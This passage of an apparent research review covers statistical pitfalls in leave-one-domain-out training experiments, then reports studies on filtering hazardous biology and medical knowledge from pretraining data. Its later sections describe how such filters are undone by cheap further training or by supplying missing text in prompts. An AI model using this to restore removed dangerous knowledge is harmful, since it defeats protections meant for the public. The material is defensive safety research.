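A researcher can show that a domain matters by finding a loss when it is removed, but to show that no domain is necessary, they have to show that every loss is small. Failing to find a significant loss is not enough, because an experiment with only ten test trials would probably find none, whichever domain was removed.

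*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for claims that shrinking a model leaves its accuracy practically unchanged, and recommends an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. For a claim that a domain isn't necessary, only losses matter, so one test is enough.

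The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards could let them pick the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models with different internal designs. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

Macar and colleagues did not set a margin. Without one, a researcher can still calculate the smallest margin that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for another test of what models can report about their own workings. With a 5 per cent error rate, this margin is the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors, and the data rule out any larger loss.

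| Domain removed | Observed loss | Largest loss not ruled out, if ± is a standard error | Largest loss not ruled out, if ± is a 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 6.1 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| Language tasks | 3.3 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| Safety | 2.9 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Instruction following | 2.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| Science | 2.5 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Mathematics | 1.7 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| General | 1.3 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
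| Code | 0.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

Suppose the researchers had decided in advance that a domain is necessary if removing it lowers the score by at least 7.2 points, half of the full score. On the standard-error reading, the data would rule out necessity only for science, mathematics, general and code. On the half-width reading, they would rule it out for every domain except multilingual. These tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the claim that no domain is necessary requires all eight tests to succeed, which makes a false claim less likely.

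The evidence that no domain is necessary is stronger if the capability only has to survive in some form. With the earlier pass mark of 3 points, the model trained without multilingual data passes by 5.3 points, or 2.3 standard errors, and the other seven models pass by more. At that mark, the claim holds up statistically for these particular trained models.

The experiment was also too small to find moderate losses reliably. Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. On the standard-error reading, the smallest loss that this one could detect with 80 per cent power is

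$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 2.8 \approx 8 \text{ points},$$

more than half of the full score of 14.4. With correction for eight comparisons, it is 10 points. A domain could therefore be responsible for a third of the capability, and the experiment would probably miss it.

More test trials would help, and they require no training. Detecting a loss of 3 points with 80 per cent power would take about seven times as many trials per model. Adding trials without an injection may help more than adding trials with one. The starting model's detection score has a margin of 2.4 points, but 5,000 injection trials would contribute at most 0.7, so most of the uncertainty must come from the false-alarm rate, which Macar and colleagues seem to have measured on fewer than 500 trials.

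### Training the same model twice

More test trials measure one model's score more precisely, but they don't show how another model trained on the same data would score. *Projected Distillation* (2026) estimates that scores in its experiments varied about fifty times as much between training seeds as between repeated tests of one model. Three models that differed only in their training seed solved 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 per cent of the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. If a leave-one-domain-out experiment had used the first seed for the full mixture and the second for the model without books, it would have shown a loss of about 44 points even if removing the books had no effect.

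*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found smaller but still important differences when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model with LoRA, the method used in the introspection experiment. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.4 points between seeds, while the largest effect in the study was 6.3 points. To detect an effect of size $\Delta$ with 90 per cent power, a researcher needs about

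$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds for each dataset, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. This gives 11 seeds for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2, since halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. The variation was specific to accuracy. All three seeds produced models that always reasoned in Greek, as intended.

Preference training is sometimes much more stable. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model learned to describe internal activity in words, a task closer to introspection. Across five seeds, DPO raised the model's score for conveying the gist by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

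The statistical significance of the multilingual loss depends heavily on which of these cases the introspection experiment resembles. The loss would still be about 2.1 standard errors if the detection score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, but only 0.9 standard errors if the standard deviation were 4.4 points.

The eight removals provide an indirect check because they are separate training runs on largely the same data. If seeds alone caused a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the eight scores would probably have been much more spread out. Their spread suggests a variation between runs of at most 2 or 3 points. But if all eight runs used the same seed, they also started with the same additional weights, which would hide some of the variation. About ten short training runs on the full mixture, each with a different seed, would show directly how much the score varies when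 the data stays the same.

### Capabilities that appear in only some runs

Emergent capabilities pose a more serious problem, because an average score can hide the fact that some seeds learn a capability and others don't. Baherwani and colleagues tracked when abilities appeared in Pythia models, with ten seeds for each size. In the smaller models, some seeds learned to continue a repeated sequence and others never did, although all had the same training data. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned to do it.

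Zhao and colleagues' work on random emergence showed that the data can change a model's probability of success rather than its level of performance. They took a model with 500 million parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and retrained it on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the models scored almost zero on MMLU. At 10 per cent, they split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored at least about as well as guessing. The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss, so a smoother measure would not have removed it.

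One run per domain is close to useless when a capability appears in only some training runs. Suppose it appears in 70 per cent of runs, whichever domain the researcher removes. The probability that all eight removal runs show the capability is $0.7^8$, or about 6 per cent. In the other 94 per cent of experiments, at least one domain would appear necessary although none is. A single run can also miss a real effect. If removing a domain lowers the probability of success from 90 to 50 per cent, a run without that domain will still succeed half the time.

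Even ten seeds are often too few. If the capability appears in seven of ten runs on the full mixture and in four of ten without code, Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37. If the true probabilities are 70 and 40 per cent, detecting the difference with 80 per cent power takes about 42 seeds for each dataset, or 378 runs for eight removals and the full mixture.

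Doing 378 runs is affordable for post-training but not for pretraining. If cost is proportional to the number of preference pairs, then at the price estimated earlier for Olmo 3, a DPO run on 5,000 pairs would cost about $45, and 378 runs would cost about $17,000. Repeating the whole Olmo 3 project 378 times would cost about $1 billion.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds, measuring how much the difference varies, deciding on the smallest effect worth finding, and then calculating how many runs to make. For pretraining, researchers usually make as many runs as they can afford. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts each training run, not each test, as one observation. Its data-removal experiments mostly use three to five seeds for models of up to 64 million parameters,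 one to three for models of 163 million and 431 million, and only one for some of the largest. When a run doesn't reach a given level within its training budget, the study records that budget as a lower bound on the training needed, so a slow run isn't treated as a permanent failure.

Another compromise is to repeat only the most important comparison. The 3-billion-parameter experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens, too many to repeat every configuration. The researchers instead trained two additional seeds for one configuration, with and without the method they were testing. The effect had the same direction across seeds in every category of practical task, but ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points on a grammar test.

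*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) saves compute in a different way, by fitting many data experiments into one training run. To estimate the variation due to chance, the researchers continue training for 2,000 steps without changing the data and measure all the scores every 100 steps, which gives 20 observations. This takes little compute, but fluctuations within one run can't be used to tell whether a model trained from another seed would have failed to learn the capability. Combining experiments in one run also works only if the changes don't interfere with one another, which is unlikely when a change removes a whole domain.

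### Wrong labels and leakage

Statistical tests assume that the experiment removed the data its label describes. Macar and colleagues sorted the preference pairs by each prompt's identifier, which may record the dataset the prompt came from rather than its subject. A Persian question about fractions could be labeled multilingual and so stay in the training data when mathematics is removed.

Such leakage makes a domain look both less necessary and more sufficient than it is. If the multilingual pairs include questions about science, programming and everyday life, training on them alone is closer to training on a mixture. That might explain why multilingual data was the only domain to match the full mixture, though no one has tested this.

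If each document contributed a fixed amount to a capability, failing to remove a tenth of a domain would hide only a tenth of the domain's effect. But when a small amount of data is enough for the capability, the remaining tenth can hide the whole effect, as the French text left in English web pages did for GPT-2.

Researchers can check whether any of the removed domain is left by reading a random sample of the remaining data. If they read 400 pairs and find none from that domain, they can be 95 per cent confident that such pairs make up less than about 0.75 per cent of the remaining data. At a minute per pair, this takes less than seven hours. In a set of 5,000 pairs, 0.75 per cent is at most 37 pairs, too few to matter much, but in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens it is 75 billion tokens, more than enough for a model to learn to program.

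A stronger check is to train two models, one without the text labeled as belonging to the domain and one without any text that might belong to it. If both models score about the same, leakage probably isn't hiding an effect. This takes one more training run per domain, and the stricter removal also discards useful text from other domains. That loss could itself lower the score, so the check also needs a control run that removes the same amount of other text.

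### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A test can't show a loss if the model already scores as low as possible. This floor effect often occurs in small models, which can't yet do what the researcher wants to trace. A ceiling effect can also hide a loss, because a model that answers 199 of 200 questions correctly may lose a good deal of skill before its score falls noticeably.

A low score can also have causes other than a lack of knowledge. In the multiple-choice experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the models that scored near zero did worse than guessing because they didn't answer in the required form. Removing data that teaches this form could lower a score from 25 per cent to zero without removing any knowledge of the subject.

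The usual remedy is a continuous measure, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found that small models' losses on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, correlated strongly with a large model's losses across different training datasets, even when the small models did no better than guessing. For introspection, a researcher could compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the start of the reply, as Macar and colleagues did in some of their other experiments. This takes less computation than generating and grading a reply. However, a continuous measure can change when the capability doesn't, so the researcher still needs the original test to determine whether the capability is present.

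Another remedy is to use a test with a wider range of difficulty. In the introspection experiment, researchers can adjust the difficulty by changing the injection strength. The domain scores all come from a single strength, at which the full mixture scored 14 out of 100. Testing at the four strengths used for the official copies of OLMo would take four times as many trials but no additional training.

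### Familiarity with the test

A domain may appear to teach a capability when it only makes the model familiar with the format of the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) showed how large this effect can be by comparing 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those released after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

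The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because newer ones had already seen similar data during pretraining.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned only the older models on the practice material, and these models then outperformed their unmodified copies by about as much as newer models did. The second changed the question format on ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models did no better than older ones when the researchers measured which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation, but they led by 11 or 12 points when the same answers were listed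 as options A to D and the model was asked to choose.

Familiarity also changes how much training a capability seems to need before it emerges. On MMLU, older models scored above chance only at about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training, roughly the amount used for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After the models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, their scores began to rise above chance at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly the amount used for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

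In a leave-one-domain-out experiment, removing examination questions could therefore look like removing knowledge. In the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, the only necessary text was also the only text in the test's format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend training every model on the same practice material before testing it. This takes little compute compared with pretraining. Their multiple-choice material has about 30 million tokens and their mathematical material about 200 million, and each model trained on it three times.

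When tracing a capability, however, this remedy can erase the effect the researcher is trying to measure. If the researcher removed mathematics from pretraining and then fine-tuned every model on 600,000 mathematical problems, the fine-tuning might restore the missing capability. It is safer to fine-tune on questions in the same format but on different subjects. Fine-tuning on general multiple-choice questions was enough to remove the newer models' advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, so the material doesn't have to match the test closely.

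Practice is even less suitable for introspection, because practising on injected concepts would teach the capability itself. Researchers can vary the wording of the test instead. Macar and colleagues tried seven wordings on two finished assistants. Three gave moderate detection rates and no false alarms, while two others gave lower detection rates and more false alarms. Even the trial number in the prompt can matter, since "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma claim to detect a thought about apples. Repeating the domain comparisons with the three reliable wordings would triple the number of test trials but require no new models.

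### From small models to large ones

Most pretraining experiments use small models, so their results are useful only if larger models respond to data in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues trained models of several sizes on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six kinds of text. Results from models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those from models with 760 million, which used 175 times as much computation. Results from the smallest models, which used 1/370 as much computation as the largest, were less reliable on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

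*DataDecide* (2025) compares 25 collections of training text, with three random seeds each and models of up to 1 billion parameters. Ranking the collections by the scores of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two collections would be better at 1 billion parameters in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

To keep such comparisons fair, researchers usually train all the small models with the same settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that this is an important source of error, because the best settings differ between datasets and the developers of a large model will look for the best ones. With two versions of one web dataset, slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, reversed their ranking.

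A single update shows how this can happen. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the change in test loss is approximately

$$\Delta \approx -\eta\, a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 c,$$

where $a$ measures how well the update suits the test and $c$ how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose dataset A has $a = 3$ and $c = 20$, while dataset B has $a = 2$ and $c = 2$. With a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.029 and B by 0.020, so A is better. With a learning rate of 0.2, A lowers it by 0.20 and B by 0.36, so B is better.

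The researchers tested 23 datasets, six of which they made by removing one domain from the Pile, a large public collection of text. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small models and a larger, individually tuned one was below 0.75. Reducing the small models' learning rate to less than 0.0001 raised the correlation above 0.92. The researchers recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual.

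This remedy requires no extra compute, but it applies to loss more than to capabilities, because a model trained with such a small learning rate learns slowly and may never acquire the ability. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. Its largest models had 1 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that the method works for models the size of a modern assistant.

Even a correct ranking would not settle whether a domain is necessary, because the answer can depend on the size of the model. Larger models often learn the same thing from less data. When Zhao and colleagues tested models whose training data was 10 per cent multiple-choice questions, only some of the 500-million-parameter models learned the format, but the 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently did. A small model may therefore need a domain that a large one can do without, because the large one can learn enough from the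 small amount of relevant data in other domains. A domain can also look unnecessary in a small model even though a large one needs it, because removing the domain has no visible effect on a capability that the small model never had.

The best available check is to repeat the removal at several model sizes and see whether the effect grows or shrinks. If researchers scale the training text in proportion to model size, training computation grows with the square of model size. Adding models half and a quarter as large as the main one then adds only 31 per cent to the computation. A steady trend over three sizes would support a prediction for a somewhat larger model, but a capability that appears abruptly may not follow the trend.

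## What experiments on filtering dangerous knowledge have shown

Filtering dangerous text out of the training data is a leave-one-domain-out experiment in which the researcher hopes the removed domain is necessary for the dangerous capability. A filter for text about biological weapons succeeds if the model lacks that knowledge but keeps its other abilities. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can continue its training, so the filter's effect also has to last through attempts to teach the model the missing knowledge.

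### What the proxy tests measure

Researchers can't responsibly publish a test of how to build a weapon, so they use a proxy, a harmless subject closely related to the dangerous one. A model that lacks the harmless knowledge probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too. The most common proxy test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Its biology questions cover subjects such as virology and laboratory techniques.

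WMDP tests factual knowledge. It doesn't test whether a model can interpret a photograph of an experiment, use software tools or guide a beginner through practical work, all of which could matter more to someone trying to cause harm. Its scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

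They therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second, called the cloze version, has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and take the most probable one as its choice.

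Small models know too little about dangerous subjects for a filter to make a visible difference. Rathi and Radford therefore used medicine as a proxy, with biology as the neighbouring subject the model should still know. Medicine has many existing exams, but it is much larger and more widely discussed than weapons development, so filtering it is a different task.

### A one-third reduction above chance

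*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered data and another on data from which a classifier had removed harmful documents. They took the filtered data from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of documents.

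The unfiltered model answered 33.7 per cent of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8 per cent. The difference is only 2.9 percentage points, but a model that knew nothing would still score 25. The share of the above-chance score that survived filtering is

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.67,$$

so filtering removed about a third of it. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, these scores mean that the unfiltered model knew about 12 per cent of the answers and the filtered model about 8 per cent.

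Both scores have a margin of 0.4 points. If these margins are standard errors, the reduction could be from about 22 to 44 per cent. The team tried several filter settings before choosing one, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. At the chosen setting, the filter caused no significant drop in performance on chemistry and biology, general knowledge, code, prose or mathematics.

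A classifier that did well on test documents did not always make a good filter. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents that a language model had generated, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate. When they added it as a second check after their main classifier, the combined filter slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the generated ones.

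### Filtering biology out of 550 billion tokens

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They built two filters from 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from biology papers. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. This took out 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and approved almost half, so the filter removed 5.0 per cent. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the amount of training constant.

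| Training data | Multiple choice, stricter version (%) | Cloze version (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

On the cloze version, the strong filter lowered the model's score to the level of guessing. On multiple choice, it removed only 42 per cent of the above-chance score, and the weak filter removed 50 per cent. Some of the remaining score may reflect skill at choosing between options rather than knowledge of biology. The weak filter's multiple-choice score was 1.4 points lower than the strong filter's, but with 868 questions a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

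General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter left it almost the same. The model trained on weakly filtered data had a higher average mostly because its score on one reading test rose by 7 points.

The test suited the filter unusually well because the researchers took their list of terms from a collection of papers published with WMDP, including some that the question writers had used as sources. A developer who wants to block a less clearly defined danger won't have such a good description of what to remove. The list was also crude. In a labelled sample, it caught 98 per cent of documents about the proxy subject, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were about that subject.

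### Teaching the knowledge back, or supplying it in the prompt

Removing knowledge after training takes less compute than filtering the training data, but the effect is easy to undo. Earlier safeguards that did this usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training on the unwanted subject. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Further training on encyclopedia articles didn't give them the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid a safeguard called circuit breaking. That method trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text.

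However, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the model's original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing time. Getting the data may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

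The filtered models could also use information in a prompt that they had never learned. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because filtering had left their general ability to read and reason intact. A model with web search could find such text itself, but so could its user. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards held up when a model was both trained further and given the abstract.

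This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could offer everyone a filtered model and let only approved researchers connect it to a database of the missing knowledge.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on deliberately false biology documents, but this often raised the proxy scores instead of lowering them. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the tests. If so, the higher scores don't mean the models learned any correct biology.

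### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that classifies whole documents has to keep or discard all of a history article that contains two paragraphs about treating cholera. Rathi and Radford's filter classifies each token, so it can drop the medical passages and keep the rest. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

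One experiment on models with 521 million parameters compared token and document filters that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of the text. Token filters could make a model as bad at predicting medical text as document filters did, while doing less damage to its predictions of biology text.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. Let $L_{\text{filtered}}(C)$ be the loss on medical text of a filtered model trained with an amount of computation $C$, and let $C'$ be the amount with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss:

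$$L_{\text{full}}(C') = L_{\text{filtered}}(C), \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}$$

When a placeholder replaced the medical tokens, the largest models predicted medical text only as well as unfiltered models trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large slowdown. For example, if each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 10 per cent, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss about 17 per cent higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a loss about 50 per cent higher. The figure of 7,000 is also uncertain. If training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so the estimate seems to depend on extending the curve to models smaller than any in the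 experiment.

The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical examinations. They also answered common health questions, and another language model graded the answers. Token filtering reduced the correctness of these answers by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text, and by up to 20 according to a caption. Document filtering reduced it less. Scores on science and other subjects outside biology did not noticeably fall.

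The 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much computation. In the largest models, restoring normal performance on medical text took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after a standard unlearning method, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. This 1.5-fold advantage is much smaller than the more than tenfold advantage over post-training safeguards in the biology experiment. However, that experiment used a larger model and different safeguards, and it measured question answering instead of loss.

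Token filtering also made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions. After a little of this training, a model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these filters depend on classifiers, which make mistakes. Rathi and Radford labelled their first examples with a sparse autoencoder, then trained a much smaller classifier to label the whole corpus. This classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, they flipped some of its labels at random. Flipping a tenth of them would raise the error rate from 11 to about 19 per cent. Small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective, but further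 errors did less harm once the labels were already poor.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove any text that might be medical. This also removes a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn most harmless subjects from what is left. In the experiments, stricter filters gave a better balance between medical and other abilities as models grew, although they lowered performance on non-medical subjects.

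The developer may not need to label tokens by hand. Classifiers trained on sentence or document labels were only slightly worse at choosing which tokens to remove than classifiers trained on token labels. Token classifiers trained on a weaker model's labels could also become more accurate than those labels, whereas document classifiers could not.

Changing how the model learns may work better than deleting data when much of the dangerous text is unlabelled. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and used labelled text on that subject to update mainly that module. Switching off a module removes most of what the model knows about its subject. This worked about as well as filtering when the labels were complete, and removed the targeted knowledge far better than filtering when they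 were partial. It also lets a developer offer models with different abilities after a single training run.

The same study shows that a model can learn a lot about a subject from text on other subjects. One model was trained on a collection of children's stories sorted by topic, without the stories about deadlines. It predicted those stories as well as a model trained on the whole collection did 65 per cent of the way through its training. The first model apparently learned most of the vocabulary and grammar, and probably some of the plots, from the other stories.

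### Does filtering work better in larger models?

So far, filtering has had a larger effect in larger models. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size on the removed subjects but stayed small on the others. Rathi and Radford found the same for medicine.

Experiments on proteins show why this can happen. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict things such as how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it.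 For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Larger models learn more from the data they have, so the advantage of training on viral proteins grew with model size.

The researchers also used an equivalence test to show that filtering had practically no effect on how well the models predicted non-viral sequences. But the damage to viral predictions was uneven. In the largest filtered model, one family of viruses accounted for about 78 per cent of the loss in sequence prediction. A developer who looked only at the average could overestimate how much the filter limits the model's abilities with other viruses.

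Training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about 80 dollars of computing time, even for the largest model. Larger models cost more to retrain and needed more text as a share of their original training text. Rathi and Radford found instead that this share fell in larger models. Part of the disagreement may come from how the share is calculated, because their larger models were originally trained on more text, while all of the protein models were trained on the same amount.

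None of these experiments used a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. All of these studies removed factual knowledge, and they don't show whether filtering could remove a capability learned from many sources.

### Making the effect last longer

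*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

They measured how much medical text each model then needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

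| Parameters | Filtering alone (million tokens) | Filtering and suppression (million tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20 |

Suppression made the filter much harder to undo, and its advantage grew with model size. Undoing the filter still took very little data, however. The largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens, and 2.09 million is roughly 0.01 per cent of that. Suppression also made the largest model somewhat worse at answering biology questions than filtering alone did.

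The filtered model without suppression recovered after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. So little text could not replace all the missing medical knowledge, so the model probably learned mainly the style and common vocabulary of medical papers. This measure may make filtering look easier to undo than a test of medical knowledge would. On medical questions, the suppressed model remained worse than the filtered one throughout further training, but by the end it was no worse than a token-filtered model.

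*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves dangerous sentences in the training data but puts a special marker in front of them, so that a model can keep the knowledge and learn when to refuse to share it. This avoids losing useful science, but the dangerous knowledge remains in the model's weights.

### What developers say they filter

Companies disclose little about how they filter the data for their own products. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned removing harmful text before training, but none had explained precisely what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked the result.

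OpenAI gave one of the clearer statements about filtering training data in August 2025, when it released a model with public weights. The model's documentation, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), describes filtering harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters OpenAI had already used for GPT-4o. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that large companies could afford such filtering but were too secretive for outsiders to know whether they did it.

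OpenAI's descriptions of a newer model are less specific. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union's AI Act, describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and mentions screening for illegal content. It does not mention weapons or biology. The training data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a processing pipeline designed partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI may still use its earlier filters as part of its safety filtering, but neither document confirms this.

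Anthropic says, in similarly general terms, that the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was cleaned and filtered by several methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about another recent language model, whose developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data and plan to add filters for individual harms later.

Developers of specialised biology models have been more open. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins and found that the model became substantially worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins.

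## What "every domain sufficient, none necessary" means for filtering

The filters that worked in these experiments removed text on a subject, such as biology or medicine, and the models lost much of their knowledge of it. In the introspection experiment, a model could gain the capability from any of eight kinds of data, which makes filtering harder. If a dangerous capability works the same way, a developer could remove several kinds of data without reducing it.

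### How much a filter has to remove

Filtering prevents a capability only if the model can't learn it from the remaining data. In the toy model, training on any $k$ of $n$ domains produces the capability, so at most $k-1$ domains can stay. The developer therefore has to remove

$$n-(k-1) = n-k+1$$

domains. With eight domains, that means one domain if the capability needs all eight, five if it needs four, and all eight if any one is enough. Removing five of eight equal domains would take out 62.5 per cent of the data and much of what makes the model useful. Removing all eight would leave nothing to train on.

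The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a developer can only remove whole domains. Real filters work on documents or even single tokens, so they can remove part of every domain. Suppose 2 per cent of the preference pairs in every domain share an ingredient, such as correcting a false assumption, and this ingredient teaches the capability. A developer could then discard the 100 pairs that contain it, instead of all 5,000 as filtering by domain would require. But the developer first has to know the ingredient, and nobody has identified one for introspection.

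Filters also miss things, so the amount of relevant data matters as well. If a corpus holds $M$ tokens that teach a capability and a model needs $m$ of them to learn it, the filter has to catch more than

$$1-\frac{m}{M}$$

of the relevant text. With 1 billion relevant tokens and a model that needs 100 million, catching slightly more than 90 per cent is enough. With 10 billion relevant tokens, the filter has to catch more than 99 per cent. If a better model needs only 10 million, the figure rises to 99.9 per cent. The 98 per cent that O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught would be enough in the first case but not in the other two.

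### Skills, facts and the text around them

The argument against filtering is strong for general skills, because they usually have many sources. Models learned to calculate slopes from program code and from exam questions, and learned the rules for a grammatical construction from sentences that didn't contain it. The argument is much weaker for specialised facts. A model can't learn from cookery or case law which mutation makes a particular protein unstable, and the few papers that report it may be the only source.

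Two reviews broadly support this distinction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reach a similar conclusion. In the studies they review, filtering out whole fields of science or engineering gave lasting protection, but filtering for simple tendencies, such as toxic language, or for niche scientific topics did not.

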